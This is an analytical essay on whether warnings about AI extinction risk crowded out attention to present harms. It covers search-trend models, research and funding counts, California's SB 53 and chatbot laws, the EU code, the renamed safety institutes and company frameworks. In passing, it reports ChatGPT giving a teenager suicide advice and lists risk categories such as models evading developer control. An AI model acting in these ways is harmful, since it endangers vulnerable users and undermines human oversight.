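Interest in existential risk from AI surged in spring 2023. Late that year, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, seems to have made the first attempt to test whether present harms lost attention as a result. He says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to those who work on present harms.

He began with Google searches, using data from January 2022 onwards. His causal model has three variables: interest in existential risk (*X*), interest in AI generally (*G*), and interest in one present harm, or in a person or organisation that works on such harms (*Y*). General interest in AI affects the other two, and interest in existential risk may affect *Y*. In its simplest form the model amounts to

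*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cG* + *e*

where *a* is a constant and *e* stands for everything else that affects *Y*. The number that matters is *b*. If it is negative, interest in existential risk reduces interest in the other subject. Including *G* is necessary because the release of a striking new model makes people search for everything to do with AI, and without it *X* and *Y* would seem to help each other merely by rising together.

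For most of the 14 subjects he tried, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk (*b*) from zero. Copyright was the only subject with a clear negative effect: when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. An effect of that size would move a subject from its 50th percentile to about its 38th. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 standard deviations.

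These estimates are correct only if nothing hidden in *e* also affects *X*. Suppose viewers search for both AI extinction and the league after a television debate between someone who fears extinction and the league's founder, Joy Buolamwini. The model would show fear of extinction raising interest in the league, even though the debate caused both increases. A hidden cause like this can conceal real displacement, and one with the opposite effect can make displacement appear where there is none. For example, people search for copyright because of music, films and school essays as well as AI. If those searches happened to dip in the spring of 2023, the dip would look like an effect of extinction fears. Grunewald himself calls the copyright variable fairly uninformative and his search evidence weak.

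His confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because search interest in one week resembles interest in the week before. A hundred weeks of data therefore contain much less information than a hundred independent observations.

Grunewald's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is easier to explain in other ways. On Twitter, critics who work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the surge as before it, and three of them, Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender, gained many followers at once. Some of those new followers may have wanted to hear them argue about extinction, in which case their audiences grew without much extra attention going to present harms such as biased software.

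On policy, he pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. He counted the British summit a few days later as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The warning had reached senior politicians by then. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the president of the European Commission echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament.

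Grunewald also considered the environment as a comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet few people complain that climate change distracts from it. He did not find this reassuring, because almost everyone who cares about near-term environmental damage also cares about the climate, which leaves almost nobody to complain. In rich countries, air pollution's share of deaths has fallen while concern about the climate has grown, but it might have fallen faster without that concern.

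Later evidence mostly agrees with his finding of little or no effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent drop in concern about present harms, and the number of Swedish articles on short-term risk increased. Copyright had been neglected, but by the spring of 2025 AI developers faced nearly 30 lawsuits over it, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the warnings, a comparison his model also lacked.

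Grunewald now thinks the question matters less than he once thought. He argues that if people agreed on how large each risk is, they would also agree on whether attention to extinction is a distraction. Such agreement would settle whether diverting attention is justified, but not whether it has happened. A campaigner against biased software would want to know whether it has happened even if she came to fear extinction herself.

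### Two fields that seldom meet

Most researchers who study AI's dangers work in one of two fields. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability and present harm. AI safety aims to make systems reliable and controllable, and many of its founders were worried about extinction. If safety had grown at the expense of ethics, we might expect ethics to be much smaller than safety.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

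These totals put a rough limit on how many ethics papers safety research could have displaced at those conferences. Pure ethics papers made up 2.9% of everything presented. If every pure safety paper had been an ethics paper instead, the figure would have been 5.7%. About 94% of the papers belonged to neither field, and many of those were about making AI more capable, so a young researcher who gave up studying bias could have moved to many areas other than AI safety.

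The limit is generous because this count of "safety" work includes research on jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Much of that research would exist even if nobody worried about extinction.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage little with each other's work. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how far they engaged with the other field, and checked a sample themselves. They labeled 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

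Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, though only 1.48% of ethics papers did so. This fits Häggström's impression that the ethics camp complains more.

Such a wide separation makes it less likely that established researchers switched from one field to the other. Someone who studies how people can appeal against a computer's refusal of a loan has different training from someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and would probably not have changed subjects because of an open letter. Students might, since they have yet to choose a subject. The separation is also less complete than the headline figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample, 51% had published in both safety and ethics.

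Where AI safety and AI ethics overlap, work in one field can help the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both study misleading benchmarks, weak governance and the misuse of AI. Both also use methods for explaining a model's decisions, which safety researchers use to study control and ethics researchers use to study bias. A better method might therefore help someone wrongly refused a loan, whichever field funded the research.

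Researchers' publication histories would be better than totals for detecting displacement. One could count how many researchers who published on bias before 2023 later moved to existential risk, and compare that with how many moved to other subjects or left for industry.

### Why companies study models before release

Research inside AI companies does seem to have shifted away from ordinary harms. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. The researchers conclude that ethics and bias now get attention only from universities.

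Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted eight company papers on misinformation and two on copyright. They found no company or university papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

They blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, but do not test one explanation against the other. Several of their findings fit the commercial explanation better. A pending lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to avoid studying copyright, which a belief that AI may kill everyone does not. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, perhaps because the company wanted to keep its findings from competitors. Research on alignment, which means getting a model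 to behave as its developers intend, also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

Some work done before release addresses ordinary harms rather than extinction, such as training a model not to produce racist abuse.

Only 6% of the universities' papers covered the high-risk areas, which complicates both explanations, because universities have no chatbot to protect and fewer reasons to follow a company's view of existential risk. The share may be low partly because university researchers cannot see what happens when people use the products. The companies hold the records of conversations and failures and seldom share them. A company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity also has a motive to withhold them.

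Concern about extinction has probably influenced which pre-release problems some companies work on, such as whether a model might act on its own or resist control. One could test whether this concern also reduced their work on ordinary harms by comparing Anthropic, whose head signed the 2023 extinction statement, with Meta, none of whose leaders did. After the adjustment for authorship, the sample includes just over 60 papers from each company, but it omits papers that appear only on Meta's own website. If Meta neglects bias and addiction as much as Anthropic does, fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main cause.

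### Who pays for which work

A few very rich people have paid for much of the work on existential risk. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic's essay, names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders and credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

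Funders of work on ordinary harms have also promised large sums. On 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several from the first group, launched Humanity AI, a programme that is to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education and work.

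| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336 million | AI safety grants over several years, as AlgorithmWatch gave it in 2025 |
| Ten foundations, November 2023 | Over $200 million | A pledge without a timetable |
| Humanity AI, October 2025 | $500 million | A pledge for five years |

On these figures, ordinary harms do not obviously receive less funding, but the comparison is rough. It sets money already given by one funder against money promised by many, and some of the 2023 pledge may be counted again in the 2025 one. It leaves out Tallinn's grants, government money and what the companies spend on their own safety teams. Humanity AI also has a wider purpose than preventing harm, and some of its money may go to making AI useful in schools. Funding for ordinary harms is substantial, but we cannot say what share of the total it makes up.

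Grunewald also found that the Algorithmic Justice League and two similar organisations won major grants from the Ford or MacArthur foundations in 2023, some well after the spring surge. But a foundation can take many months to decide on a grant, so he looked too early to detect a slow change in priorities.

Open Philanthropy's other large causes were global health and farm animal welfare, so the money for its AI safety grants is more likely to have come from malaria nets than from studies of biased software. Work on present AI harms is more likely to lose funding at a foundation that already paid for it and then added existential risk to the same budget.

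Public lists of grants cannot show whether work on extinction displaced work on lesser harms, because they include only successful applications. A foundation's rejected applications would be more revealing, especially if its staff had recorded their reasons. If a foundation approved projects on hiring software one year, then rejected a similar, well-rated project the next year, when it first funded work on extinction, that would be some evidence of displacement.

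## What AI laws, regulators and company safety rules leave below the line

When legislators define the harms a law covers, they also make it fairly clear which harms it leaves out. Written rules are therefore the best test of the threshold effect, in which a harm goes unregulated because it falls below the line that marks the worst category. They can also be used to check a premise in Swoboda and colleagues' formal version of the distraction claim, that political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

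### California's threshold of more than 50 people

In September 2025 California passed the first American state law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, gives its text. Under the law's definition, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

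- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The invented cases below apply this definition.

| Invented case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reason |
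|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and one release seriously injures 51 people | Yes | More than 50 victims, one incident, listed conduct |
| The same release injures 50 people | No | One victim too few |
| A chatbot encourages 6,000 users to kill themselves, each in a separate conversation, and they do | No | Separate incidents, and no listed conduct |
| Fraudsters use cloned voices to steal $2 billion from 100,000 people | No | Separate incidents, and humans direct the fraud |

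The 6,000 suicides would probably fall outside the definition even if they all happened on one night after a faulty update. A lawyer might then call them a single incident, but the definition's list of conduct does not include encouraging suicide, which California treats as a different crime from murder.

A chatbot company could plausibly contribute to many deaths one at a time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, but if it answered even one in ten thousand of them dangerously, that would be 120 people a week.

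SB 53 does cover some smaller harms. A developer that loses control of one of these models must report it to the state within 15 days if even one person is hurt.

The law is also fairly lenient about the risks it does cover. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

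SB 53 adds to companies' duties under other laws and removes none of them, so a gap in SB 53 leaves Californians unprotected only if those other laws have the same gap.

### What California requires of companion chatbots

AI laws do address suicide. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill from the same session on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm, and requires them to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

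Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or the actual damage, whichever is greater. SB 53 covers a greater harm, catastrophe, but gives victims no such right, although they could still sue under ordinary law.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it. OpenAI supported the bill, one of 13 on children's online safety that Newsom signed that day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The state Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*).

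The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. From July 2027, operators must assess these risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child will be able to chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator must notify a parent with a linked account or quickly connect the child to a crisis line. Independent auditors will check that operators comply.

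SB 53 also relies mainly on risk assessments before release, published safety policies and incident reports. Legislators may have borrowed these tools from the debate about catastrophe, in which case concern about the worst risks helped protect children from lesser ones. But child safety rules in Britain had required similar assessments since 2020, so legislators could have borrowed from those instead.

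These laws give adults much less protection. If a 40-year-old man comes to depend on a chatbot and neglects his family, the self-harm protocol covers him, but little else does. He is excluded from most of the other protections because he is over 18, not because the harm falls short of catastrophe.

Newsom's vetoes also suggest other reasons for gaps. In October 2025 he rejected an earlier bill on children's chatbots because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban. He didn't argue that the state had already dealt with the gravest risks.

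### Four compulsory risks in the European code

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, as they explain in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

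CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a company must always assess under the code:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers

Discrimination is among them only where manipulation exploits characteristics such as race or religion. But a company must also list other risks its model might pose, using examples in the code. The examples include discrimination, child abuse material, intimate images published without consent, and risks to privacy, public mental health and the environment.

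The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the European market, and be able to spread widely. Bias in ranking job applicants could fail the first condition, because much simpler software has the same fault. That condition doesn't depend on severity, so a company could leave even severe bias out of the full assessment, however many applicants it affected.

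The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected politicians had agreed on.

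The final code partly met this objection. Companies must now draw on the examples when they compile their lists, but they still judge which of the risks are systemic. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI (2025) describes the four compulsory categories as those that need "particular attention".

The rest of the AI Act counts against calling this a threshold effect, because it has separate rules for AI in hiring, credit, education, welfare, policing and migration. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. The act also bans some uses outright, including scoring citizens by their social behaviour and most software that infers employees' emotions. These rules therefore give a job applicant rejected by biased software more protection than the code could, because the code applies to the makers of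 large models and not to the employers who use them.

The timing of the two sets of rules is less reassuring. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while most of those for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the later set, in most cases to as late as December 2027. It said that technical standards were not ready and that European companies needed relief from regulation. One would expect a delay like this if extinction warnings had drawn attention away from discrimination, but companies would have wanted that relief whether or not anyone feared extinction.

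Staffing could be a better sign of priorities. The drafting chairs backed a proposal for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, out of 200 working on the act. Half the staff would be a large share to assign to a few companies' models, but national authorities, whose staff are not counted in the 200, do much of the work on AI in hiring, credit and policing.

### Why the British and American institutes dropped bias

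In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team to work on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

The American institute changed in a similar way. In March 2025 Wired reported that its outside partners had received new instructions to work on reducing "ideological bias", and that references to AI safety and fairness had been removed. In June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also to look for foreign influence in models made by rival countries.

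Both institutes were created in response to fears about the most advanced AI, and later lost their work on bias but kept their work on weapons. A critic of extinction warnings could reasonably cite them as examples of a threshold effect.

The British remit doesn't fit that explanation well. Fraud and child abuse images are ordinary AI harms, far less severe than a catastrophe, yet the government gave them more prominence when it dropped bias. It separated crime and security from social fairness. The institute has also looked beyond weapons and crime. Its December 2025 report on AI trends included a survey in which about a third of people in Britain said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

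In the United States, concern about extinction and concern about bias lost official support at the same time. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which Grunewald had cited as evidence that warnings about extinction left room for other harms. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. If fear of extinction had pushed bias off the agenda, officials should have been talking more about extinction.

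The clearest evidence for a political explanation comes from outside the institutes. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule or software harms one group more than others without any intent to discriminate. Many complaints about biased algorithms are of this kind. The order covered housing, lending and employment generally, and AI was not its main subject. People lost protection against biased software because the government opposed a whole branch of discrimination law.

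Severe-risk institutes may still have made the change easier. A minister who wants to stop work on bias can present the decision as a return to the most serious dangers, which the public may find more acceptable than an open attack on fairness. The ranking would then have provided an excuse for a decision made for other reasons. Moses similarly thinks the stigma of genocide makes lesser violence look respectable.

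When an institute stops working on bias, the loss to victims depends on who else deals with it. Britain's Equality Act covers decisions made with software as well as those made by managers, and the data protection regulator can investigate how companies use personal information. Neither provides the access to unreleased models that the institute has, so some faults may be found only after the models are in use. The drafting chairs of the European code point out that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

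### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

Companies set their own thresholds in the documents that define when a model is too dangerous to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of five companies, including OpenAI, with the risks in the European code.

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not persuasion. OpenAI limits it to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required OpenAI's published plan to address risks well below that threshold.

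When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it would handle the subject through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion was still regulated, but the change weakened one kind of control. Under the first framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards, and it had already rated GPT-4o "medium". The limits on political campaigning apply to customers, and the company usually enforces them after someone has broken them.

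OpenAI's revision of its framework is the best example of a threshold effect in a company's rules. The revision added the line for severe harm and removed a pre-release check on persuasion. The company could answer that persuasion is hard to measure, since an experiment that changes opinions about a tax is little evidence that a model could swing an election. That would be a good reason to doubt the old rating, but not to think that the harm is small.

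The European code partly closes the gap. OpenAI signed it and so must assess harmful manipulation, one of the code's four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the code's publication. The code may have encouraged this, but the company had also studied manipulation for years.

The code's definition covers only persuasion aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that talks one lonely user into spending her savings would not meet it. Her protection would depend on the company's other policies and on consumer law.

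Anthropic also separates the two levels. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. In April 2025 the company described a separate approach for other harms, which it sorts into physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and harm to individual autonomy. It addresses these through testing, monitoring and its rules for users.

A separate policy is useful only if people work on it. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests for models. By then Adam Raine's parents had sued the company over his death, and the case had drawn wide publicity. The lawsuit seems to have done more to get this harm addressed than a general promise to handle it elsewhere.

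### How many laws deal with each kind of harm

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), argue that influential plans for governing AI leave out much documented harm. They compare research on how large models affect individuals, societies and the natural world with the topics that international governance initiatives cover. They call the difference a "visibility gap" and blame it on prominent policymakers' reliance on speculative risks and "selective seeing".

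Their argument concerns international initiatives up to mid-2024, when summits and new institutes on advanced AI had recently drawn much attention. Ordinary legislation since then has had a different emphasis. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025. Eight of the main ones cover the following subjects.

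| California law of 2025 | Main subject |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk |
| SB 243 | Harm to users of companion chatbots |
| AB 621 | Sexual deepfakes |
| AB 489 | AI that poses as a doctor or nurse |
| AB 853 | AI-made images and recordings that carry no label |
| SB 524 | Police reports written with AI |
| AB 316 | Defendants who blame an AI's independent actions |
| AB 325 | Pricing software shared by competitors |

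Only one of the eight laws is about catastrophe. The selection is not a random sample, and counting laws gives a narrow rule on police reports the same weight as SB 53. Even so, legislators in California, where most leading AI companies are based, seem to have had time for lesser risks too.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, notes that some states were considering bills on the most advanced models while others focused on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. In May 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown, but it had passed no law on extinction or catastrophic AI risk. Britain's Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, while ministers kept postponing a promised bill on the most powerful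 models.

Legislatures have been willing to pass laws against sexual deepfakes because the victims are easy to picture and almost nobody defends the practice. Measures against discrimination have had less success. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but its legislature initially postponed the start from February to June 2026 after companies objected to the cost. Opponents did not need to mention extinction to stop the bill or delay the law.

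California does have rules on discrimination by software. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 make clear that the state's employment discrimination law applies when an employer uses an automated system to choose between applicants. A rejected applicant may still struggle to prove that the software was biased, because she cannot see how it scored other people.

The visibility gap that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe is easier to find for environmental harm. None of the eight California laws deals mainly with AI's use of energy and water, and SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out damage that builds up over years. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use, but documentation alone doesn't reduce it. Environmental harm also received little news coverage, so its absence from these laws may reflect a general lack of interest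 more than any threshold set for catastrophe.

Like counts of articles, these counts cannot show what legislatures would have passed if nobody had warned of extinction. The California legislature spent much of 2024 debating a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and some of that time might otherwise have gone to a bill on hiring software. But the debate did not stop work on other harms. In the weeks before Newsom vetoed the predecessor, he signed 17 bills on generative AI.

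### National laws that would override the states

American states can cover the harms that a catastrophe law leaves out, but only as long as Congress lets them. Since 2025 the White House and many technology companies have wanted a national law that would override, or "preempt", state rules on AI.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, so the people most worried about catastrophe did not see it as a victory. A Senate draft in September would have gone further on safety by putting a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

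A law of this kind could produce a much stronger threshold effect than SB 53 does. Congress could, for example, give the government power to stop a model that might help make a pathogen, and in the same law cancel state rules on hiring software without replacing them. Job applicants would then lose protection from biased hiring software as part of a bargain over catastrophic risk. Whether either draft would do this depends on which state laws it overrides and what its duty of care includes.

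In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a national framework to override conflicting state laws. It proposed to spare state laws on child safety, and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. Under such a framework, children would probably keep the protections in SB 1119, but job applicants in Colorado might lose their protection against algorithmic discrimination. That difference has more to do with politics than with how serious each harm is.

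Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes national rules in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Rule or proposal | Who has duties | Main harms |
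|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Mass casualties and very large property losses |
| SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Harm to children |
| AI Act, rules on listed uses | Providers and users of systems for hiring, credit and similar decisions | Discrimination and other harm to rights, health and safety |
| Amodei's proposals | Leading AI laboratories | Dangers from rapid advances in the most powerful models |

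Amodei's measures apply to laboratories, so they would do nothing directly about a landlord who screens tenants with a cheap, biased program, but they would not prevent a state from regulating the landlord. An amendment could also require outside testers to look for ordinary harms, such as a model's tendency to encourage suicidal users, and this would burden a laboratory little compared with a 60-day delay. A clause that cancelled state discrimination laws, however, could remove the only rule that protects the tenant.
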